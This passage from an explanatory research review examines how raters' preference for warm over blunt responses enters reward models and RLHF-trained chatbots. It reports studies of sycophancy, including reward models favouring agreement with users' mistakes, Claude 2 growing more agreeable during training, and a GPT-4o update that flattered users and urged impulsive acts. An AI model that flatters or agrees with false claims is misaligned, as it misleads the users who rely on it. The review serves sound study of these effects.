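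NVIDIA also asked raters to explain each choice in writing. Someone could search those explanations for complaints about tone, but this would probably undercount the choices that tone affected, because raters may be as unaware of the effect as Nisbett and Wilson's students were.

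## Do some raters penalise bluntness more than others?

Some raters probably do penalise bluntness more than others. Raters' age, values and empathy all predict which responses they prefer, and people may take criticism of themselves harder than criticism of a stranger. Expertise doesn't seem to make raters indifferent to tone. But most of this evidence compares whole chatbots, or responses that differ in content as well as tone, so it doesn't show how much any rater penalises bluntness.

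### Criticism is harder to take when it is about you

A critical review of the meal-kit plan matters more to the plan's author than to a stranger. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that flattery is harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves. Blame also concerns the user's view of themselves, so it should be harder to judge calmly.

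People who are criticised may also suspect the critic's motives. John, Blunden and Liu (2019) found in *Shooting the Messenger* that people dislike those who bring them bad news, especially if they believe the messenger means them harm. They disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger's motives were kind. A warm opening may therefore help partly by showing that the criticism is well meant.

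In one of these studies, according to The Psychologist, people also judged the bearer of bad news less competent. Amabile's students judged negative book reviewers more competent, but the reviews weren't about the students' own books. That may explain the difference, though reporting bad luck also gives someone less chance to show intelligence than criticising a novel does.

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, but the responses didn't necessarily criticise the raters. Someone who asks a general question about abortion, for example, hasn't presented their own work or conduct for judgement. Comparing raters who wrote the prompts with raters who didn't could therefore understate how much being the target of criticism affects ratings.

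*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared participants' ratings of 1,920 chatbot conversations with ratings by strangers. The participants acted out an emotional situation with a chatbot and then rated its politeness, empathy and overall quality, among other things. Three strangers later read each conversation and rated it on the same questions. Their scores correlated with the participants' scores at only 0.32.

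Much of that gap may be noise. The strangers' agreement with one another was close to chance, at 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for overall quality. The formula used above for NVIDIA's raters gives the average of three such overall ratings a reliability of about 0.27. Even if everyone had the same taste, scores that unreliable would be unlikely to correlate much above 0.5 (the square root of 0.27) with the participants' scores.

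One result suggests that involvement matters. The participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or upsetting, while the strangers' ratings didn't clearly differ between the two. But the participants were role-playing, and the researchers didn't vary how critical the chatbot was.

The third study in *What Users Cannot See* comes closer to testing how raters respond to criticism. In it, 94 people in the United States read strangers' posts about their problems, along with responses that GPT-5.6 had written as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. The therapist-style responses were more likely to question the user's view of events, and the friend-style ones were more likely to agree with it. Participants rated the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.78 for therapist-style and 2.87 for friend-style on a scale from 0 to 4.

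The raters apparently didn't mind some gentle pushback, but this was a weak test of whether they would penalise disagreement. Across the larger set of responses, the friend-style ones endorsed the user's account only 13 percentage points more often than the others. If each endorsement added 0.6 points to a rating, that gap would raise the average by less than 0.1 points (0.13 × 0.6). Both kinds were also soothing, so nobody was rating harsh criticism.

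The onlookers also missed 40% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, even when the researchers took a majority vote. People who don't notice approval can't give a response much credit for it. Strangers may be just as bad at noticing what would hurt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts had only poor to fair agreement with the writers' own labels (0 to 0.45).

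Users know better than onlookers how a response made them feel, but they can still be wrong about whether it helped. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) describes a crossword experiment in which users considered one model clearly more helpful than the others, although it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles.

### Younger raters gave rude responses lower scores

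In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 7,500 PRISM conversations that people from 74 countries had with 21 models. Each person had rated two to four responses to their own message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers used Google's Perspective API, which classifies comments, to estimate how likely each response was to show qualities such as compassion, reasoning or toxicity, and used those estimates to predict the logarithm of its score.

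A positive number in the first column below means that responses with the quality scored higher. The other columns show how the effect differed for raters under 45 and for raters who thought it important that AI reflect their values or cultural perspectives. An asterisk marks results that passed the researchers' strict threshold for evidence.

| Quality of the response | All raters | Difference for under-45s | Difference for those who want AI to reflect their values |
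|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | 1.22* | 0.09 | −0.29* |
| Compassion | 0.18* | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Respect | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Curiosity | −0.16* | 0.16 | 0.22* |
| Personal story | −0.65* | −0.32* | −0.09 |
| Toxicity | −0.66* | −0.86* | 0.20 |

Raters under 45 penalised toxicity considerably more than older raters. This is fairly direct evidence that some groups penalise rudeness more than others, but the program defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", and an unreasonable response deserves a low score whatever its tone. A response can also be blunt without being toxic, such as "This plan loses money". White raters also appeared to penalise toxicity more than other raters, though the evidence fell just short of the threshold. There was no clear difference between men and everyone else.

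Raters who wrote more toxic messages gave toxic responses higher scores than other raters did, perhaps because they minded the toxicity less.

Raters who wanted AI to reflect their values still preferred well-reasoned responses, but less strongly than other raters did. They liked curiosity more, and liked compassion and respect about as much. If reasoning is a fair proxy for substance, these raters have a smaller *a* and a similar *b*, so tone would matter more relative to substance in their ratings. But a response can sound well reasoned and still be wrong, so they may care just as much about accuracy as other raters do.

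Culture could matter too. Someone used to frank criticism from teachers and colleagues might read the blunt review of the meal-kit plan as normal. Kyrychenko and colleagues didn't test this in their PRISM analysis, which used only conversations in English and didn't compare countries. To test it well, researchers could show people from more and less direct cultures the same blunt criticism in their own languages, and check that the translations sounded equally blunt.

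### More empathic raters preferred a different chatbot

In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) studied more than 1,300 comparisons of responses to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it. The raters were judging advice to someone else, and had filled in a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's feelings and how much they share them. The researchers split the raters into more and less empathic halves and ranked nine models for each half.

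Raters as a whole ranked Meta's Llama-3-70B fifth, but the more empathic raters placed it in the top two. The less empathic raters ranked Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Raters described Llama as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen in 58%. In the example responses, nearly half of Llama's answer acknowledged the person's feelings before the advice began, while Qwen's answer was more neutral and moved quickly to suggestions.

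Llama used fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", than any other model in the study, so this result doesn't show that empathic people dislike directness. Llama also used the fewest emotional words. Perhaps these raters wanted someone to acknowledge the problem and then give firm advice. We can't tell from this comparison, because the models' advice differed in quality as well as wording.

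The results for nationality are less reliable. Qwen's ranking differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, which Wang and colleagues connect to greater empathy among the British. In their table, though, the Americans had the higher empathy scores. Only 26 raters were American, compared with 181 British, so a few people's preferences could have changed the American ranking.

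### Specialists notice tone too

Specialists can check advice more easily than lay people, so tone should influence their ratings less. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of medical chatbots, notes that responses rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Patients who can't spot those problems may prefer the warmer response.

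But medical knowledge doesn't stop people noticing tone. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence* (Tvrda, Burton and colleagues, 2026), 20 stroke clinicians, 20 stroke researchers and 20 stroke survivors or carers compared charities' leaflets with ChatGPT's answers, without being told which was which. Clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer 34% of the time, researchers 54%, and survivors and carers 49%.

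Clinicians and researchers both rated the leaflets as more empathetic than ChatGPT's answers, while survivors and carers saw no clear difference. Yet the researchers chose ChatGPT's answers slightly more than half the time. They evidently noticed the difference in empathy but didn't let it decide their preference, which is what a developer would want from someone rating usefulness. The clinicians preferred the leaflets, but they also found them easier to understand, so we can't attribute their preference to empathy alone.

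Stroke survivors generally disliked very direct answers. One called an answer "very clinical" and wanted something "a wee bit of sugar-coated". But another praised an answer for being "really straightforward and down the line", and some found an emotional tone patronising in information about practical support. The same person might want reassurance about recovery but a plain list of phone numbers for local services.

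Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found that lay people were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, while clinicians gave the highest scores for quality and empathy to answers about endocrinology. This is weak evidence that the two groups have different tastes, because lay people's average satisfaction with the two specialties differed by only 0.09 points on a five-point scale, less than the uncertainty in either average, and the two groups answered different questions.

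Lay people preferred the AI's answers to doctors' answers, rating them 3.96 and 3.05 respectively. The doctors' answers averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471. Longer answers from doctors tended to get higher satisfaction ratings, and their shortest answers may have seemed curt, incomplete or both.

Some specialists can be expected to care more about tone because it is their subject. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person tried to support another. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 questions. In one set of conversations, for 48% of the responses that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the response showed validation or understanding.

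One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this dismissed the other person's trouble by treating it as something everybody feels. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. Communication experts might therefore penalise a cold response more than lay raters would, while an accountant reviewing the meal-kit plan might care only about the price.

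Expert ratings aren't necessarily closer to what the person seeking support felt. On six questions about empathy, agreement with support seekers was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement.

Groups of raters can differ in how strongly they react to tone and still agree about which of two responses is kinder. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that AI responses usually matched or beat doctors' responses for empathy, whether patients, clinicians or third parties rated them.

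### An average can hide people who prefer bluntness

Suppose 100 people rate two reviews of the meal-kit plan, one gentle and one blunt, that give the same advice. Seventy prefer the gentle review and thirty prefer the blunt one. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the data won't show that anyone preferred the blunt review.

Smaller panels can also exaggerate the majority. If three people chosen at random vote on each pair like this one, the gentle review wins about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784), although only 70% of people prefer it.

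Scores can give a different result from votes because they record how strongly people feel. Suppose the two groups rate the reviews for usefulness like this, out of five:

| | Gentle review | Blunt review |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people who prefer gentleness | 4 | 3 |
| 30 people who prefer bluntness | 2 | 5 |
| Average of all 100 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The gentle review wins 70% of the votes but has the lower average score. Something similar may explain an odd result in PRISM. Toxic responses got lower scores on average, but after accounting for their other qualities, they were more likely to be a rater's top choice. Perhaps some people hated them while others liked them best. The researchers took logarithms of the scores, which would strengthen this pattern by giving very low scores extra weight.

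The pooled result is most misleading when the minority has something in common. If the thirty people who like bluntness are all experienced programmers, a gentle style could be the wrong choice for most code reviews, even though it wins overall. Similarly, Llama-3-70B ranked fifth overall even though it was popular with empathic raters.

A 70% win rate doesn't prove there are two groups, however. Everyone might choose the gentle review seven times out of ten, depending on their mood. Researchers need many ratings from each person to tell these possibilities apart, as Movva and colleagues had for Community Alignment.

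Pooling can also hide how often raters confuse tone with usefulness. In the table, gentle wording raises the rating by one point for seventy people and lowers it by three for the other thirty, so the average value of *b* is −0.2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). Tone changed every person's rating by at least a point, but it appears to have almost no effect because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. If each person would have fixed the price equally well after reading either review, seventy people mistook harshness for unhelpfulness and thirty mistook it for helpfulness.

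## How does a preference about tone pass into a reward model and the model trained on it?

A reward model converts raters' choices into scores, and training makes a chatbot's high-scoring responses more common. These steps can turn raters' mild preference for warm wording into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Researchers have traced a preference for agreement from ratings to reward models to chatbots, but they have much less evidence about tone. They have also found that some of the bias toward agreement comes from what a model learned before anyone rated its responses.

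### A reward model turns percentages into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score, *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Responses with equal scores each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the gap as the log-odds of winning:

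r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

To train the reward model, developers adjust it to make this loss as small as possible, on average, across all the pairs in their data:

loss = −ln P(chosen response beats rejected response)

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points lower, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

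Here is an invented example. Raters compare many pairs of responses that have the same content, and the warm one wins 60% of the time. If the reward model gives the warm response a probability P of winning, the average loss is:

−0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap in scores is P − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when P is 0.6. The reward model therefore learns to score the warm response higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The loss does not depend on why raters preferred the warm response.

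Now suppose raters compare correct and incorrect responses written in the same tone. The errors are hard to check, so they prefer the correct response only 55% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, in favour of the correct response.

If the two effects add, as they do in the rating equation, a warm but wrong response outscores a blunt but correct one by:

0.405 − 0.201 ≈ 0.205

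Putting that gap back into the first formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.205)), or about 0.55. The reward model predicts that the warm, wrong response will win 55% of the time, even though raters prefer correct responses when the tone is the same.

The effects might not simply add. Perhaps 10% of raters spot the error and always choose the correct response, while the other 90% go by tone alone and choose the warm response 60% of the time. The first two comparisons would still give 60% and 55%, and the warm, wrong response would win 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), which is nearly the same result as before.

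### Training can turn a small gap into a large one

When developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model. Without that restraint, it might learn strange responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the chatbot's probabilities differ from the original ones. If *q*(y) is the original probability of a response y and *p*(y) is the new one, training tries to maximise:

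Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

r(y) − β ln(p(y) / q(y)) − β = constant

Solving for *p*(y) shows that it is proportional to q(y) × exp(r(y) / β). Dividing the result for response A by the result for response B gives their new odds:

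p(A) / p(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.205 multiplies the odds of the warm, wrong response by exp(2.05), or about 8. If the original chatbot gave the two responses equally often, the trained one would give the warm, wrong response about 89% of the time, even though only 55% of raters preferred it.

The size of the change depends heavily on β, which developers choose. Training would multiply the odds by only 1.23 at β = 1, but by about 60 at β = 0.05. In the alternative where 10% of raters spot the error, the factor would be 5 at β = 0.1.

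These figures also assume perfect training. The mathematical account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly assumes unlimited preference data and an exact solution to the training problem. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops short of the exact solution, so the factor of 8 illustrates the effect but doesn't predict its size in practice.

### The damage depends on whether warm, correct responses are available

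A biased reward model doesn't necessarily make a chatbot less accurate. In the same example, the highest score goes to a response that is both warm and correct. If the original chatbot produced all four combinations equally often, training with β at 0.1 would have this effect:

| Response | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct | 0.61 | 25% | 86.6% |
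| Warm and incorrect | 0.41 | 25% | 11.6% |
| Blunt and correct | 0.20 | 25% | 1.5% |
| Blunt and incorrect | 0 | 25% | 0.2% |

The chatbot has almost stopped being blunt, but its accuracy has risen from 50% to 88%.

The result is very different if the chatbot's responses are rarely both warm and correct. Suppose that 49% of its responses are initially warm and incorrect, 49% are blunt and correct, 1% are warm and correct, and 1% are blunt and incorrect. After the same training, 78% of its responses are warm and incorrect, and its accuracy has fallen from 50% to 22%.

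Warmth and error are most likely to occur together when a chatbot has to give bad news. A chatbot can easily be warm and correct when it explains how to boil an egg. This is harder when the meal-kit owner asks for a review of the plan, because the easiest way to be warm is to approve of it. The harm from a preference for warmth therefore depends partly on how often warmth and error occur together in the chatbot's own responses.

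### A preference for agreement reached Claude 2's reward model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for sycophancy in human ratings, in the reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2, and in the responses that this reward model favoured. The chatbots it studied are now several generations old, but few later studies have covered all three steps.

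In one study, GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but a feature that wins 56% of the time is worth 0.24 points of reward, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the trained model producing it by about 11.

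A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a preference of similar size but raised doubts about what it means. An AI judge scored how far responses agreed with or challenged users' claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable response was preferred about 59% of the time. The figure was about the same in Chatbot Arena, but only about 52% in Community Alignment.

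The users were often right, and in those cases agreeing with them was the better response. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while HH-RLHF's raters favoured it by 3 and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even sensible ratings can cause problems, because if users are usually right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

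If the warm responses in a dataset also tend to be more complete, a reward model might learn to penalise bluntness even if its raters cared only about completeness.

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a convincing response that agreed with the misconception higher than a short correction. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time.

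The short corrections are the closest thing in the study to blunt criticism, but they may have done poorly for reasons other than bluntness. They lacked the explanation, so they were less useful. The comparison also favored the agreeing responses, each of which was the best of 4,096 attempts as judged by another of Anthropic's reward models, whereas people had written the short corrections.

Finally, the researchers used the reward model to improve responses in two ways and looked at how the responses changed. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Choosing from up to 32 responses made the chatbot less likely to accept a wrong answer that the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

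They also measured sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. During training, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give more positive feedback on a piece of writing when users said they liked it than when they said they disliked it. The second tendency is the most relevant to the meal-kit owner, who will probably describe the plan with some enthusiasm. GPT-4 judged only which feedback was more positive overall, so "more positive" could mean a kinder tone, a more favourable verdict or both. The rest of the study measured agreement.

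Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model also consistently selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful responses before the conversation. This suggests that the model's ordinary scores didn't make full use of what it had learned about truth.

The results don't show that ratings caused most of Claude 2's sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues note that some was present before reinforcement learning began. They argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but training did not remove it.

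### Reward models don't share people's taste in flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add more of it while changing as little else as possible. Three people then compared the two versions of each response, and the researchers checked whether four reward models gave the higher score to the version most of the three preferred.

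Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50% each.

The sycophancy test comes closest to testing tone, but it mixed tone with agreement. In one example, a plain response about the benefits of exercise became one that called the user's question "insightful" and marvelled at how perfect exercise was. This changed the wording far more than the opinion of exercise. However, the test questions all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the researchers defined sycophancy as excessive agreement. A response that flattered the user about modern art would probably also have agreed that it is lazy.

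People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But they often chose it in different comparisons, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 40.6% of them. A developer who checked only how often each group chose the flattering response would have found almost no problem.

AI judges, which many developers use in place of human raters, were much more biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. A chatbot trained on these judges' choices may flatter users more than human raters would want.

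Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took responses that raters had rejected, rewrote them to add flattery or another feature, and labelled them as worse than the responses raters had chosen. This lowered average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed the reward models' general performance. For sycophancy, though, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured flattery less than people did, and the extra training made them favour it even less.

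The labels also taught the reward model about flattery only indirectly. Raters had already rejected the losing response in each new pair before it became flattering, so a reward model could learn to rank it lower because of its other faults. To isolate flattery, a pair would have to compare the same good response with and without the compliments, and developers would need to know which version people found more useful.

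Three other studies measured something closer to tone, with less dramatic results. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between raters' choices and either polite wording (−0.007) or positive sentiment (0.017). If a dataset contained only those patterns, a reward model trained on it would learn little preference about tone on average. Raters could still prefer opposite tones for different requests, and those preferences would cancel out in the overall correlations.

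*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models can favour exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that positive words tended to get higher scores than negative ones. But the prompt in that test was a request for the greatest thing ever, which a positive word answers better, so the result doesn't show how a reward model would score "This plan loses money" in reply to someone whose plan loses money.

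### Newer reward models still reward agreement with mistakes

Better reward models have reduced the problem without removing it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked how often the reward model favoured a response that agreed with it:

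| Reward model | Favoured agreement when the user was wrong | Favoured agreement when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of these models rewarded agreement with nearly a quarter of the users' mistakes, on questions where it would otherwise have favoured the right answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B was almost perfect when the user was right, but this may be partly because it favoured agreement so often.

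This test measured agreement. The study's closest measure of tone suggested the opposite, a preference for directness. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When two responses gave the same wrong answer, all five reward models favoured the one without the hedge.

Like Hosking and colleagues' raters, these reward models favoured confidence, so they could reward a blunt criticism for its certainty even if they also penalised its lack of warmth. Gentle wording can be confident too. The warm criticism of the meal-kit plan presents its arithmetic as confidently as the blunt one does.

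Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases inside the reward models. For hedging, they calculated the average difference between the internal activity that hedged and direct answers produced, then removed that pattern before the reward model calculated its score. This made the reward models less biased against hedged answers. The method failed for agreement because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

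That failure makes sense because agreement is sometimes correct, and a reward model has to distinguish those cases from the others. Warmth may be easier to remove, since a warm response and a blunt one can have the same content. But the researchers didn't test warmth. If reward models have learned to treat it as a sign of quality, removing it could have side effects too.

### ChatGPT became sycophantic after OpenAI changed its rewards

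In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company later described the update and its own mistakes in some detail.

Before the update, OpenAI already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

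A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest criticism 0.3 points above a flattering response, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering response 0.4 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the criticism leads by 0.16 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4). If the scores stay the same but the weights are equal, the flattery leads by 0.05 points. If β is 0.1 and the two responses start out equally common, training would make the criticism five times as common as the flattery in the first case, and the flattery 1.6 times as common as the criticism in the second.

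OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style. But the automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

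OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A click records how a user feels just after reading a response. The meal-kit owner might give a thumbs-up to "I'd feel good about launching this" and regret it a month later, by which time the click is already in the training data.

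This is the best-known case of user feedback making a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback. OpenAI changed several things at once, offered its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. The sycophancy it described included warm wording and bad advice, and we can't tell from clicks which of them users had rewarded.

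### Training a model to be warm made it less accurate

The four-response example does not show whether warmth and error tend to go together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published a later version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

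The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each of the chatbots' responses in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, to produce the warm responses. They confirmed with a separate measure that the models' wording had become warmer.

Next, they asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9.

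The warm models did worse when users sounded vulnerable. When a message expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without anything personal. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warm model described coughing as "an interesting response" that could sometimes provide relief.

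Any extra training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, to be cold. They used the same conversations but made the responses direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were below the warm models' in every condition. Extra training alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. The result also shows that a model can lose its warmth without becoming less accurate, though the cold responses were neutral rather than insulting.

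Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their responses were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7 points. Simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The models may have learned more than tone from the rewritten responses. If some of the warm rewrites softened corrections, as GPT-4o's rewrite of the pregnancy criticism did for Cheng and colleagues, the models could have learned to soften the facts. That would still be a realistic problem, because developers who want a warmer chatbot might create training data the same way.

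This training used no raters or reward model. The models learned to imitate examples, so the study doesn't show that people's taste for warmth causes errors. It suggests what could happen if training does pass that taste on to a chatbot. Training with a reward model might do less damage, because the reward would also favour correct answers to some extent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing the whole chain, but used an AI judge instead of human raters. They wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and a matching set that played those values down. They then trained a small Llama model with rewards from a judge that followed one set or the other. After 1,000 training steps, models inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often if their judge's instructions emphasised these values.

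The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Some randomly chosen values increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Still, the instructions asked for qualities most people would want in a chatbot, and the trained model became worse at telling users they were wrong.

### Some of the bias comes from before the ratings

Developers usually use preference data only in the third stage of training. That stage follows pretraining, when the model learns to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to follow instructions by copying example responses. If a chatbot is already sycophantic after the second stage, the raters in the third can't be the only cause of its sycophancy.

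Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three models whose developers had released a version from every stage. One of their tests, developed by Cheng and colleagues, measures whether a model validates the user's emotions, avoids giving direct advice and accepts the user's view of the situation. It is the closest of the three tests to a measure of tone, though it covers verdicts as well. The sycophancy scores were:

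| Model | After pretraining | After copying examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. The other two tests measured agreement, one with users' opinions and the other with users who wrongly challenged a correct answer. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by 4.2 points on average.

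The large rise in the second stage is partly uncertain, because pretrained models can't hold a conversation and the researchers had to prompt them differently. The small changes in the third stage are better evidence, but they don't show that human ratings have little effect, because the preference labels for Tülu 3 came mostly from an AI judge. Raters' tastes could also enter earlier, through the example responses. OpenAI says that people or existing models write these examples for its chatbots, and an existing model may have learned to be agreeable from human ratings.

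Pretraining also affects a reward model's scores, because developers normally build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built from Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

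The difference could have come from the preference data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference shrank as training went on but remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the words they were most likely to produce before they were trained to follow instructions.

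The difference between the reward models built from Llama and Gemma shrank with more ratings and mostly disappeared with about 100,000 pairs or more. But a reward model built from a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that many pairs. The difference between Llama and Gemma also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method preserved more of the original model.

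One-word answers can't show how a reward model would score a blunt review, and a preference for the word "love" isn't the same as a preference for loving language. But the experiment shows that two developers could buy the same ratings from the same people and end up with reward models that have different values. If tone behaves the same way, a reward model could penalise blunt criticism that its raters had judged fairly.

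## What corrects the bias, and at what cost?

Researchers have reduced reward models' bias toward length, confidence and flattery, and LMArena can adjust its rankings for style and sentiment. These corrections can also remove something useful, because the features they target often come with good content. None of the experiments below tested rude but correct responses, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a correction for harshness would work.

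### Leaderboards can subtract the effect of style

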